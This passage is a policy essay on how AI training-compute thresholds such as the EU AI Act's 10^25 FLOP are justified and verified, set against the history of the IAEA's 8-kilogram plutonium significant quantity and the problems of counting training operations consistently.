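# Justifying an AI compute threshold without a physical constant

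## What a compute threshold is for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium. That figure is based partly on critical mass, the smallest mass of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but no known physical fact determines that threshold.

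A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Legislators and treaty drafters have proposed many thresholds, and the values vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four of the proposals would ban training above a specified level, and those levels range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of a thousand.

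### What the number counts

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. During a training run, a computer repeatedly feeds the model data, calculates how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of this arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs in the run.

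FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip does per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can do at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, reaching 10^25 would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. But language-model training runs at only 20 to 60 per cent of the theoretical peak, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission's research service. Reaching 10^25 in the same time would therefore take roughly two to five times as many chips.

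A compute threshold uses training compute as a measurable proxy for what the finished model can do, which is the real concern. Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps: more training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with more capability, and more capability with more risk. Each of these relationships is loose. On some tasks larger models have done worse, at least for a while, and on others their scores have jumped suddenly. The risk from a given capability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

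Weighing plutonium measures the material a bomb would contain, whereas counting training operations measures the process that produced a model. That process is over by the time the model exists, and anyone who obtains the model can copy it without repeating the training.

### Three jobs for one number

Arguments about thresholds get confused partly because people use one number for three purposes: to trigger a duty to report, to mark what is forbidden, and to set the smallest violation that inspectors must be able to catch.

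The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP mainly triggers reporting. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The company must also evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. Passing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the company can contest, and the Commission can separately designate models that fall below it. A badly chosen number therefore does limited harm. If it is too low, companies do needless paperwork and officials run short of time. Something like this seems to be happening. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because the present one would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that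 tens of models would probably pass the present threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

The stakes are higher when a threshold bans training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Setting the upper threshold too low would outlaw useful and harmless work, while setting it too high would allow someone to legally build the superintelligence the treaty is meant to prevent.

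The 8-kilogram figure for plutonium sets the inspectors' target. It is the "significant quantity" in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the approximate amount for which the agency cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. Inspectors at a facility aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted that much or more over an accounting period. Reporting starts far lower, because a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to place all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards, apart from limited exemptions that it can request. The definition of diversion has no minimum either, so taking one kilogram out of a civil programme to make a weapon is also a breach.

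This makes the usual comparison between 8 kilograms of plutonium and 10^25 FLOP somewhat misleading. If the IAEA had chosen 6 or 10 kilograms instead, the same acts would still be violations. A limit on training compute is different because training models is ordinary business, and only a run's size determines whether it is forbidden. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A new run of that size would violate a limit of 10^24 FLOP but not a limit of 10^25. Because the FLOP figure defines the offence, it needs more justification than the plutonium figure.

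The same figure may not be the right target for inspectors, because they can look for chips, and a modest number of chips can do a very large computation given enough time. Scher and colleagues therefore also limit speed by requiring any linked set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s do at most 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about a week and 10^24 takes about two years, which is slow enough to discourage most cheats. Taken literally, though, the rule also requires somebody to find violations as small as three undeclared eight-chip servers in one building.

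Koopmanschap and Barten give reasons to doubt that anyone could detect a banned training run from outside the facility. Satellite images reliably show facilities of around 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them, because the cooling equipment is distinctive. That figure rests on one piece of open research, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. A hundred H100s, by contrast, fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. A facility of 1,000 H100s lies in the range where detection gets hard, and it would reach 10^24 FLOP in twelve days at full speed, or about a month at 40 per cent. So a government could think 10^24 FLOP is the right threshold for a ban and still have no confidence that inspectors would catch a run of that size. Chip tracking, informants and inspections might close this gap, but the ban alone would not.

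Researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should mark a prohibition at all. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and more reversible the consequences should be. They would use compute as an initial filter, test the models above the threshold, and use the results to decide what precautions to require. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and for the dangers they have in mind, testing the finished model would be too late. The disagreement depends on whether it is safe enough to train a model first and test it afterwards. It probably is for most models covered by EU law, but people who think a single training run might produce a system beyond human control would want a limit that applies before training, and compute is one of the few things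 they could limit then.

### Why negotiators consider compute at all

Erben and colleagues list four properties that make training compute useful to a regulator. They had in mind a European authority with legal power over companies, so each property needs to be reassessed when the parties are rival states.

Compute roughly tracks capability. In a plot of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, larger training runs reach lower prediction error. Compute is less closely linked to average performance over many tasks, and it is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task. This is a problem because governments usually worry about specific abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The link between compute and capability has also weakened. DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, gained this ability in a later stage of training that used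 only about a fifth of its training compute, and the improvement was disproportionately large.

Developers can also estimate compute before training begins. A large run uses thousands of chips for months, so a company plans it carefully, and Erben and colleagues think it would normally know one to three weeks ahead whether the run will cross a given threshold. Developers can't test a model's capabilities this early because the model doesn't exist yet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a reporting scheme in which the developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers checks the notification before granting access.

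Outsiders can check compute without seeing the model. A cloud company can tell how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without access to the customer's data or methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that because chips are physical objects, they are easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Chips are also hard to make, and according to the UN board's brief, one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

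Verifiability is the property of a threshold that changes most when a rival state, rather than a regulator, does the checking. Erben and colleagues separate two problems: checking a declared figure and finding an undeclared run. For declared runs, the Commission can demand documents and compare estimates made in different ways, although a consistent fabrication would pass. Cloud records add an independent source, but they are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. In a secret state project, the government might control both, and the records would be of very little use. Finding undeclared runs is harder still, and most methods would need international cooperation even when the suspect is a private firm.

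Finally, runs that use more compute cost more. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, on rather optimistic assumptions about price. A high threshold appeals to regulators because it exempts universities and small firms. Seven million dollars would not deter a government, so between states it matters more that very large runs need purchases, buildings and electricity, which leave traces. The advantage of a fixed threshold shrinks over time because the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled roughly every two years, so more actors can afford to reach it.

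The four properties are reasons to measure compute, but they don't determine where to set the threshold, because they hold about as well at 10^24 as at 10^26.

### Three tests for a proposed number

A particular figure therefore needs its own defence. Most existing defences can be examined by asking whether the figure tracks danger, whether both sides can measure it, and whether both will accept it and keep to it.

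A compute threshold is justified only if there is some reason to think that runs above it are markedly more dangerous than runs below it, or at least that the danger begins somewhere near it. This is a stricter test than whether compute tracks capability in general. Both parties must also be able to measure the compute used. A figure that a developer can calculate precisely from its own records is of no use to a foreign government that can't see or doesn't believe those records.

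The quantities that matter most are often the hardest to measure. Heim and Koessler describe this trade-off for AI, where risk and capability are closer to what matters than compute is, but much harder to measure. Plutonium largely avoids the problem, because more of it means more bombs and both sides can weigh it.

A threshold could do well on danger and measurement and still fail because states won't accept it. Harack and colleagues compare states without verification to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would both gain from cooperating but can't rely on each other to do it. To accept a limit, each state has to expect that the other will comply, or that it will find out in time if the other doesn't. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the 10^24 limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that limit, the United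 States and China would be giving up a scale of training that their own companies had already reached, for a figure that Scher and colleagues say governments should treat "only as guesses" until further study. Each would want to know that the other had stopped as well.

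## How the IAEA arrived at 8 kilograms of plutonium

The 8-kilogram figure starts from critical mass, which is a physical quantity but has no single value. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Neutrons also escape through the surface of the metal. A small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, so it loses too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A larger lump loses a smaller share. The critical mass is the amount of plutonium at which the reaction just sustains itself.

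That amount depends on the conditions. In denser metal the nuclei are closer together, so a neutron is more likely to hit one on its way out, and less metal is enough. Some surrounding materials reflect escaping neutrons back, which also lowers the amount. A sphere needs less metal than a flat sheet because it has less surface for neutrons to escape through. The mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) also affects the amount. *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), treats critical mass as only one of several properties that affect how useful a material is for weapons. Others are the heat and radiation the material gives off, which make a weapon harder to build.

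Physics can show that some amount of plutonium is too small for a bomb, but the amount needed to make one also depends on who builds it, how much plutonium they waste, and how big an explosion it must produce to count as a nuclear weapon. Someone had to make assumptions about all three before inspectors could have a single number.

### From the Nagasaki bomb to the 1977 guidelines

The obvious benchmark was the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. It contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium, according to *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995). Thomas Cochran, a physicist, and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that wanted tighter controls on plutonium.

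According to Cochran, government officials said for decades that a simple first bomb needed at least 5 or 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA raised the figure to 8 to allow for what a builder would unavoidably lose in manufacturing. If the base is 6.1 kilograms, the allowance is 1.9 kilograms, or almost a quarter of the total. This split is an inference, because in the passage that Cochran and Paine quote, the IAEA mentions the losses but states only the total.

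The IAEA cited a 1967 United Nations document for that total and called 8 kilograms a "threshold amount", meaning roughly the amount needed for one nuclear device. It noted that the minimum critical mass is smaller. In a footnote, it acknowledged that states with nuclear weapons had techniques for using significantly less, but called these "special cases that need not be considered here". The figure therefore included an assumption about the builder's skill. A 1992 IAEA paper stated more directly that the values relate to a state without nuclear weapons acquiring its first one.

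The number became official through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection. Under the IAEA's model agreement for these states, inspections aim to detect, in good time, any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but the agreement does not define the term. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the IAEA asked its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, to put numbers on this aim. After several years of work, the group submitted its estimates in 1977. It was careful to describe them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

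On 23 October 1977 the US State Department sent its diplomats a cable, now declassified, about how much nuclear material the IAEA should be able to detect if it went missing within a state over a year. The cable proposed 8 kilograms of plutonium. For uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, it proposed 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms in uranium with a lower concentration of the isotope. It added that 100 kilograms would also be acceptable in place of 75.

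*US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978) explained the cable to the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear plants. The numbers came mainly from the government's arms control agency. Nobody had done a formal study to derive them or rigorously checked whether they were consistent with one another.

This doesn't prove that the IAEA's advisory group was equally casual. The Americans sent the cable too late to influence the group's meeting on 28 September, as they had hoped, and the 8-kilogram figure had already been in circulation for about ten years. But a government that knew as much about bombs as anyone seems to have reused a familiar figure instead of calculating one. At least one number in the cable came from legal practice. The cable limited the total weight of low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium to 20 tonnes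 because a state could exempt that much depleted uranium from inspection. Twenty tonnes of depleted uranium is still a significant quantity.

The cable also argued that the IAEA shouldn't redefine its goals to fit what inspectors could currently manage, because any shortfall would show how much more money and research they needed. The commission's staff instead wanted goals that inspectors could reach by some foreseeable means in a reasonable time. They doubted that anyone could meet the 8-kilogram goal in a country with a large reprocessing plant, where workers extract plutonium from used reactor fuel by the tonne. They also worried that people would mistake the goal for a tolerance and assume that thefts of smaller amounts were of no concern.

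### The values in force

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* attaches two notes to its definition of a significant quantity (SQ), the approximate amount for which the making of a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The values allow for losses in conversion and manufacturing, and they "should not be confused with critical masses". These are the values:

| Material | Significant quantity |
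|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80 per cent plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

The IAEA classes the first three materials as "direct use" because a weapon-maker could use them without enriching them further or converting them in a reactor. Uranium below 20 per cent and thorium are "indirect use" because they would need one of those steps.

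The numbers have hardly changed. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) has the same table and nearly the same definition. The 1987 edition had the same figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and both figures match those in the 1977 American cable.

The IAEA's significant quantities are also the same for every state. When the IAEA wrote its inspection criteria between 1988 and 1995, it assumed that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon, regardless of what was known about that state. Since the early 2000s, it has tailored inspections more closely to individual states, based on factors such as their nuclear industry and record of cooperation. This changes how often inspectors visit and how much they check, but the IAEA still plans around the steps a state could take to acquire one significant quantity.

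The IAEA also simplifies by using one figure for nearly all plutonium. Plutonium from power reactors contains more of the isotopes that complicate a weapon than plutonium made for bombs does, and DFAT describes treating them equally as "a policy position". The reasoning is that somebody could in theory make an explosive device from any grade, even if its power were unpredictable. Negotiators gave up some precision so that no government could argue that its own plutonium should have a higher figure.

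### The 1994 dispute

In the summer of 1994, German authorities seized several small consignments of nuclear material that had apparently come from Russia. At that time, Cochran and Paine asked the IAEA to cut the significant quantity of plutonium from 8 kilograms to 1, and that of highly enriched uranium from 25 kilograms of uranium-235 to 3.

Cochran and Paine's main argument was that 8 kilograms was too high an estimate of what a bomb needs. They put the requirement at 1 to 3 kilograms, depending on the builder's skill, for an explosion much smaller than the one at Nagasaki but still able to devastate some 40 city blocks. American weapon designers had known since about 1951 that small amounts were enough. Cochran and Paine argued that by 1994 enough of this knowledge was public that the IAEA could no longer assume the builder would be a beginner. The IAEA also inspected countries with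 advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany.

They also argued that a cautious inspectorate would set its figure below the minimum for one bomb, because a state could take a little plutonium from each of several places. They said the allowance for losses wrongly raised the figure, since a builder could recover much of the "lost" plutonium.

Cochran and Paine reprinted newspaper reports of other experts' reactions with their paper. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government on nuclear weapons, thought the right number lay between the old one and the new one. He told the *New York Times* that if the number was meant to represent a hazardous amount, it should come down "at least to four kilograms and perhaps somewhat less". William Quirk, a weapons expert at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, also favoured a lower figure, provided it was economically feasible.

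Carson Mark, who had headed nuclear-weapon design at Los Alamos for two decades, vehemently disagreed. He accepted that sophisticated designers could build a weapon with less but said it wasn't clear that terrorists could, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake". His argument, as the newspaper reported it, doesn't really answer Cochran and Paine, because IAEA inspections exist to catch governments, and some governments have sophisticated designers or could train them.

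The nuclear industry objected for practical reasons. Marilyn Meigs, of the American arm of British Nuclear Fuels, said companies would have to refit all their facilities to measure smaller quantities, at ruinous expense. She suspected the real purpose was to shut down reprocessing, and pointed out that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site. Cochran was open about preferring a world without commercial plutonium.

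An example from Cochran and Paine shows why lowering the significant quantity to 1 kilogram would have been expensive. They imagine a fuel factory where about 15 kilograms of plutonium collects in the equipment each year and staff can measure the build-up to within 10 per cent. After five years the equipment holds 75 kilograms, with an uncertainty of 7.5 kilograms, which is close to one significant quantity, so the IAEA would want the factory to stop and clean it out. If the significant quantity were 1 kilogram, the IAEA would want this within the first year. Cochran and Paine meant the example as an argument for the lower figure, because five years is far too long to wait for a warning, but a factory owner would see the expense of stopping more often.

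The IAEA hardly defended its 8-kilogram figure on physical grounds. David Kyd, its spokesman, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." The agency's 121 members preferred the higher figures partly because of cost. It had 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries, and Kyd thought the $68 million it spent on inspections each year could easily double under a lower threshold.

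Bruno Pellaud, the deputy director general in charge of safeguards, replied formally in a letter on 13 September. He agreed that the values went back to analyses more than 25 years old, but said that the IAEA had reviewed them repeatedly. Each time it had weighed the mass and isotopes of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the costs of inspection, and had found too little reason to change the values. Pellaud also wrote that inspectors have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, and that this chance rises gradually with the amount, so the figure is not a sharp cutoff.

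Pellaud's last point is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that the IAEA ignores 7 kilograms, but it doesn't show that the 8-kilogram figure is correct. If somebody can make a bomb from 4 kilograms, then the IAEA can't exclude the possibility of a bomb at that amount, and by its own definition the significant quantity should be no higher. Kyd and Pellaud were defending a planning figure that member states could afford, even though the definition behind it sounds purely technical.

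### What a lower figure would cost

The US government has several plutonium figures. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the Department of Energy, which makes American nuclear weapons, uses 4 kilograms where the IAEA uses 8. He attributes the difference to different assumptions about the adversary. In 1995, according to Cochran and Paine, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required its strictest security from anyone holding 2 kilograms or more. The Department of Energy's strictest rules also began at 2 kilograms for pure metal, but at 6 kilograms for plutonium in other high-grade forms, such as oxides.

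American officials with access to the same secrets used figures from 2 to 6 kilograms. The low figures came from rules for guarding stored plutonium against theft, and guards can protect 2 kilograms about as easily as 8. Checking a foreign plant's accounts to within 2 kilograms is much harder when tonnes of material pass through it. This difference in difficulty probably explains more of the gap between the American figures and the IAEA's than any disagreement about how much plutonium a bomb needs.

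Moore points out that the significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a weapon, though people often describe it that way. The IAEA wants to inspect often enough that nobody can divert one significant quantity between visits. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure to 4 kilograms would force it to inspect about twice as often. Since the agency is chronically short of money, any change becomes a political fight among its members. He concludes that there is arguably a "hole" in the system if a state could divert enough for a weapon without detection at the current values, and that governments need to acknowledge it and keep reconsidering whether they can accept it.

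Doubling is better read as a rule of thumb than as a calculation. The timing of inspections also depends on how quickly a state could turn a given material into weapon parts, which takes days or weeks for separated plutonium and months for low-enriched uranium. Halving the significant quantity wouldn't change those times much. But it would require more precise measurement and bring in small stocks that now fall below one significant quantity, and both would cost money. Kyd guessed in 1994 that the budget would double, so the two estimates are at least of the same order. Cochran reported in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member states already kept the IAEA from inspecting as often as its own guidelines called for.

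### The 20 per cent line

The IAEA needs a second number for uranium because the danger depends on the concentration of uranium-235 as well as the weight. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapon-grade uranium contains 93 per cent or more. The IAEA divides low from high enrichment at 20 per cent.

The IAEA's rules change sharply at 20 per cent enrichment, although nothing about the metal changes abruptly there. At exactly 20 per cent, 125 kilograms of uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and makes one significant quantity. Just below 20 per cent, it takes about 375 kilograms. Under the traditional rules, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of fresh material within a month if it is above the line and within a year if it is below. Yet by DFAT's figures, a state that has enriched uranium to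 19.9 per cent has already done about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapon grade.

*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, by Brown and Glaser, traces that limit to a 1954 memorandum. President Eisenhower had offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the United States hoped to sell research reactors abroad. Government policy required the fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined that phrase. Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, had to define it.

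Hafstad reported an estimate that uranium enriched to less than about 5 per cent could not explode in any quantity. Los Alamos had also advised him that 10 per cent was unsuitable for any practical weapon, so he considered unlimited exports up to that level safe. Between 10 and 20 per cent, a weapon was conceivable, though it would take "the utmost ingenuity". Hafstad was willing to allow exports in this range because reactors would perform nearly as well on 20 per cent fuel as on weapon-grade fuel, but only if the total in any one country stayed below a cap. He set the cap to keep each country from having enough material for even one small weapon.

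The condition soon disappeared. Hafstad had expected foreign customers to want very small reactors, but American companies sold larger ones, and the fuel in a single reactor could come close to the cap. In 1958 the United States also abandoned the 20 per cent limit and began exporting weapon-grade uranium. It had exported almost 18 tonnes by 1978, when fears of proliferation led it to restore the 20 per cent limit but not the cap. In 1980 an international study described 20 per cent as a "fully adequate" barrier to use in weapons, although Hafstad had not thought it adequate on its own.

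The line was also negotiable in 1977. The State Department said in its cable that it preferred 10 per cent but would accept 20. According to Shea and Smith, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff wanted 20 because American domestic rules already used it and nobody had given a reason for 10.

For decades power reactors used uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, so few people had much reason to reopen the question. But many new reactor designs need uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). In June 2024 Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Richard Garwin (the physicist from the 1994 dispute) and two colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that a weapon-maker could use HALEU without enriching it further. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) presents this as a challenge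 to a widely held assumption. Lyman works for that organisation, which has long criticised the nuclear industry's security.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, published a rebuttal in September, and the *Science* authors replied in November. Both recommended that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) evaluate the risk. In January 2025 its head, Jill Hruby, announced that the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) quotes her as saying that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. Hafstad's cap had also been based on quantity, seventy years earlier.

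Lyman returned to the subject in November 2025 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. His article, *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel*, uses a newly declassified document, apparently the 1977 cable, to help explain the "murky origins" of the IAEA's system. The cable is good evidence that American officials once wanted a lower threshold, but weaker evidence that they were right, since they had no formal study to support their view. It does not settle how usable uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent is in a weapon, and much of the evidence on that question is secret.

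In the meantime, companies are designing products to fit just under the 20 per cent limit. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) says that most projects to develop reactors other than the standard light-water type, which is cooled by ordinary water, need hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of HALEU. In November 2026 the enrichment company Urenco agreed to enrich uranium for the Swedish developer Blykalla's first American reactor. World Nuclear News' *Urenco, Blykalla sign HALEU deal* (2026) calls it the first HALEU enrichment contract for a commercial lead-cooled reactor. Each new contract gives somebody another reason to oppose a lower limit.

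### Physics and negotiation in one number

Physics sets a minimum above zero for the significant quantity. Below some amount of plutonium, even the most skilled builder can't make a bomb, and uranium below a certain enrichment won't explode in any amount. This minimum is the same for every state, so a government can't argue that a different one applies to its own programme. The physics hasn't changed since 1945, but more people now know how to make a bomb with less plutonium, which is why Cochran and Paine thought the old number was out of date.

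The difference between the floor and 8 kilograms came entirely from people's choices. Officials assumed a builder making a first weapon, added an allowance for losses, and decided what size of explosion to worry about. Hafstad had used one kiloton, and Cochran and Paine used the same benchmark to argue for 1 kilogram of plutonium. The IAEA's figure was based on the Nagasaki bomb, which was about twenty times as powerful. Member states then decided how much inspection they would pay for, which was also a political judgement about how much risk of undetected cheating they would accept.

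The choices mattered a great deal, but physics limited the range of disagreement. The 1994 proposals ranged from 1 to 8 kilograms, and the people making them mostly agreed about what plutonium can do. The thresholds in the four proposed bans on AI training differ by a factor of a thousand, and the drafters have no equivalent of critical mass to narrow the range.

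## Counting training compute so that two states get the same figure

Two governments that agreed to ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP would still have to agree on how to count, because a training FLOP has no settled meaning. Specialists disagree about which operations belong to a training run, and some of their software uses different definitions of a single operation. A treaty limiting plutonium doesn't have to define the kilogram, which means the same thing everywhere, so rival laboratories can weigh the same plutonium and get nearly the same answer.

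Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Chips usually do both in one step. Epoch AI, a research group with a database of AI models and the compute used to train them, warns in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that some software tools count this step as one operation and others as two. Epoch AI counts two, as chip makers usually do when they state a chip's speed. A treaty could use either convention, but if each side used a different one, their figures for the same training run would differ by a factor of two even if both reported honestly.

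### Two ways to count

One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, each of which can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips would take about 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knew the type and number of chips and the 68 days, but knew only that utilisation is normally between 20 and 60 per cent, could put the total anywhere from 1.9 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

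The other method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and the active parameters are those the model uses to process a given token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each, which gives the factor of 6.

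Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The short formula therefore gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. It leaves out the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. A more detailed count by Erben and colleagues includes this work and comes to 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula is only about 6 per cent too low. Meta mostly used passages of about 8,000 tokens. The short formula would be further off for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

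The hardware method reveals less about the model because its formula doesn't include the number of parameters or the amount of data, which developers often treat as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation partly for this reason, and rival governments would probably care about secrecy even more.

### How far the methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compare the two methods on 23 models. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They cite earlier work that found a maximum difference of about twofold, but with a standard deviation that large, a few of the 23 pairs probably differed by more.

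The two methods are less independent than they look. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If a developer puts that figure into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out, leaving operations per token times tokens, which is the second formula. Made-up figures that are consistent with each other can therefore pass a comparison of the two methods unless some of the inputs come from another source, such as an electricity meter.

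Some early evidence suggests that meters could help. *FLOP around and find out*, a forum post, describes 88 artificial training jobs run on two older Nvidia chips. It estimates the number of operations from outside readings such as power draw, without looking at the code. The median error was 10.4 per cent on ordinary jobs that had not been used to calibrate the method. That is smaller than the usual gap between the two formulas, but the test used far fewer chips than the 16,384 that a large training run can use.

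Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator should treat a more than tenfold difference between a company's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That may be enough for a regulator with legal power over companies, but it would be much too lenient for a treaty, because a tenfold tolerance is as wide as the gap between a limit of 10^24 FLOP and one of 10^25.

Even combining the two estimates needs a precise rule. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both and the regulator to use an average. They recommend the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex, which is probably a slip. But if the two estimates were 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below it.

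### Which operations to include

In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks companies to generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It excludes tests of the finished model and experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, similarly leaves out versions of a model that the developer discards. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which describes the Forum as representing industry interests, would instead count all the compute a project uses.

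Negotiators would first have to decide how to count operations in different number formats. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the format has little effect on model quality for a given number of operations. The Commission, the Forum and Erben and colleagues therefore count all operations equally. Scher and colleagues use either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The two rules agree for 8-bit training, but the second would roughly double the count for 32-bit training. Inspectors would also need to know the format, because they would miss half the operations in an 8-bit run if they assumed it used 16-bit numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers also weakens the limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters, because those chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about one year instead of two.

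Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16 for some experimental models that replace most multiplications with additions. A run counted as 10^25 FLOP would then count as less than 3 × 10^23. But they get 0.16 from the energy saved, not from a count of operations, which is hard to reconcile with their view that all operations should count equally.

The count is easier to settle for sparse models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. If such a model has 400 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for any one token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, counting active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and counting all of them gives 3.6 × 10^25. Only the first figure reflects work the chips did, and Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI both count this way. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation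 in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an early draft of the guidelines, specified active parameters in the formula. The final version uses total parameters but restricts the formula to models that use all of them. Such wording needs care, because anyone who overlooked the restriction could overcount by a factor of ten.

### One run under three rules

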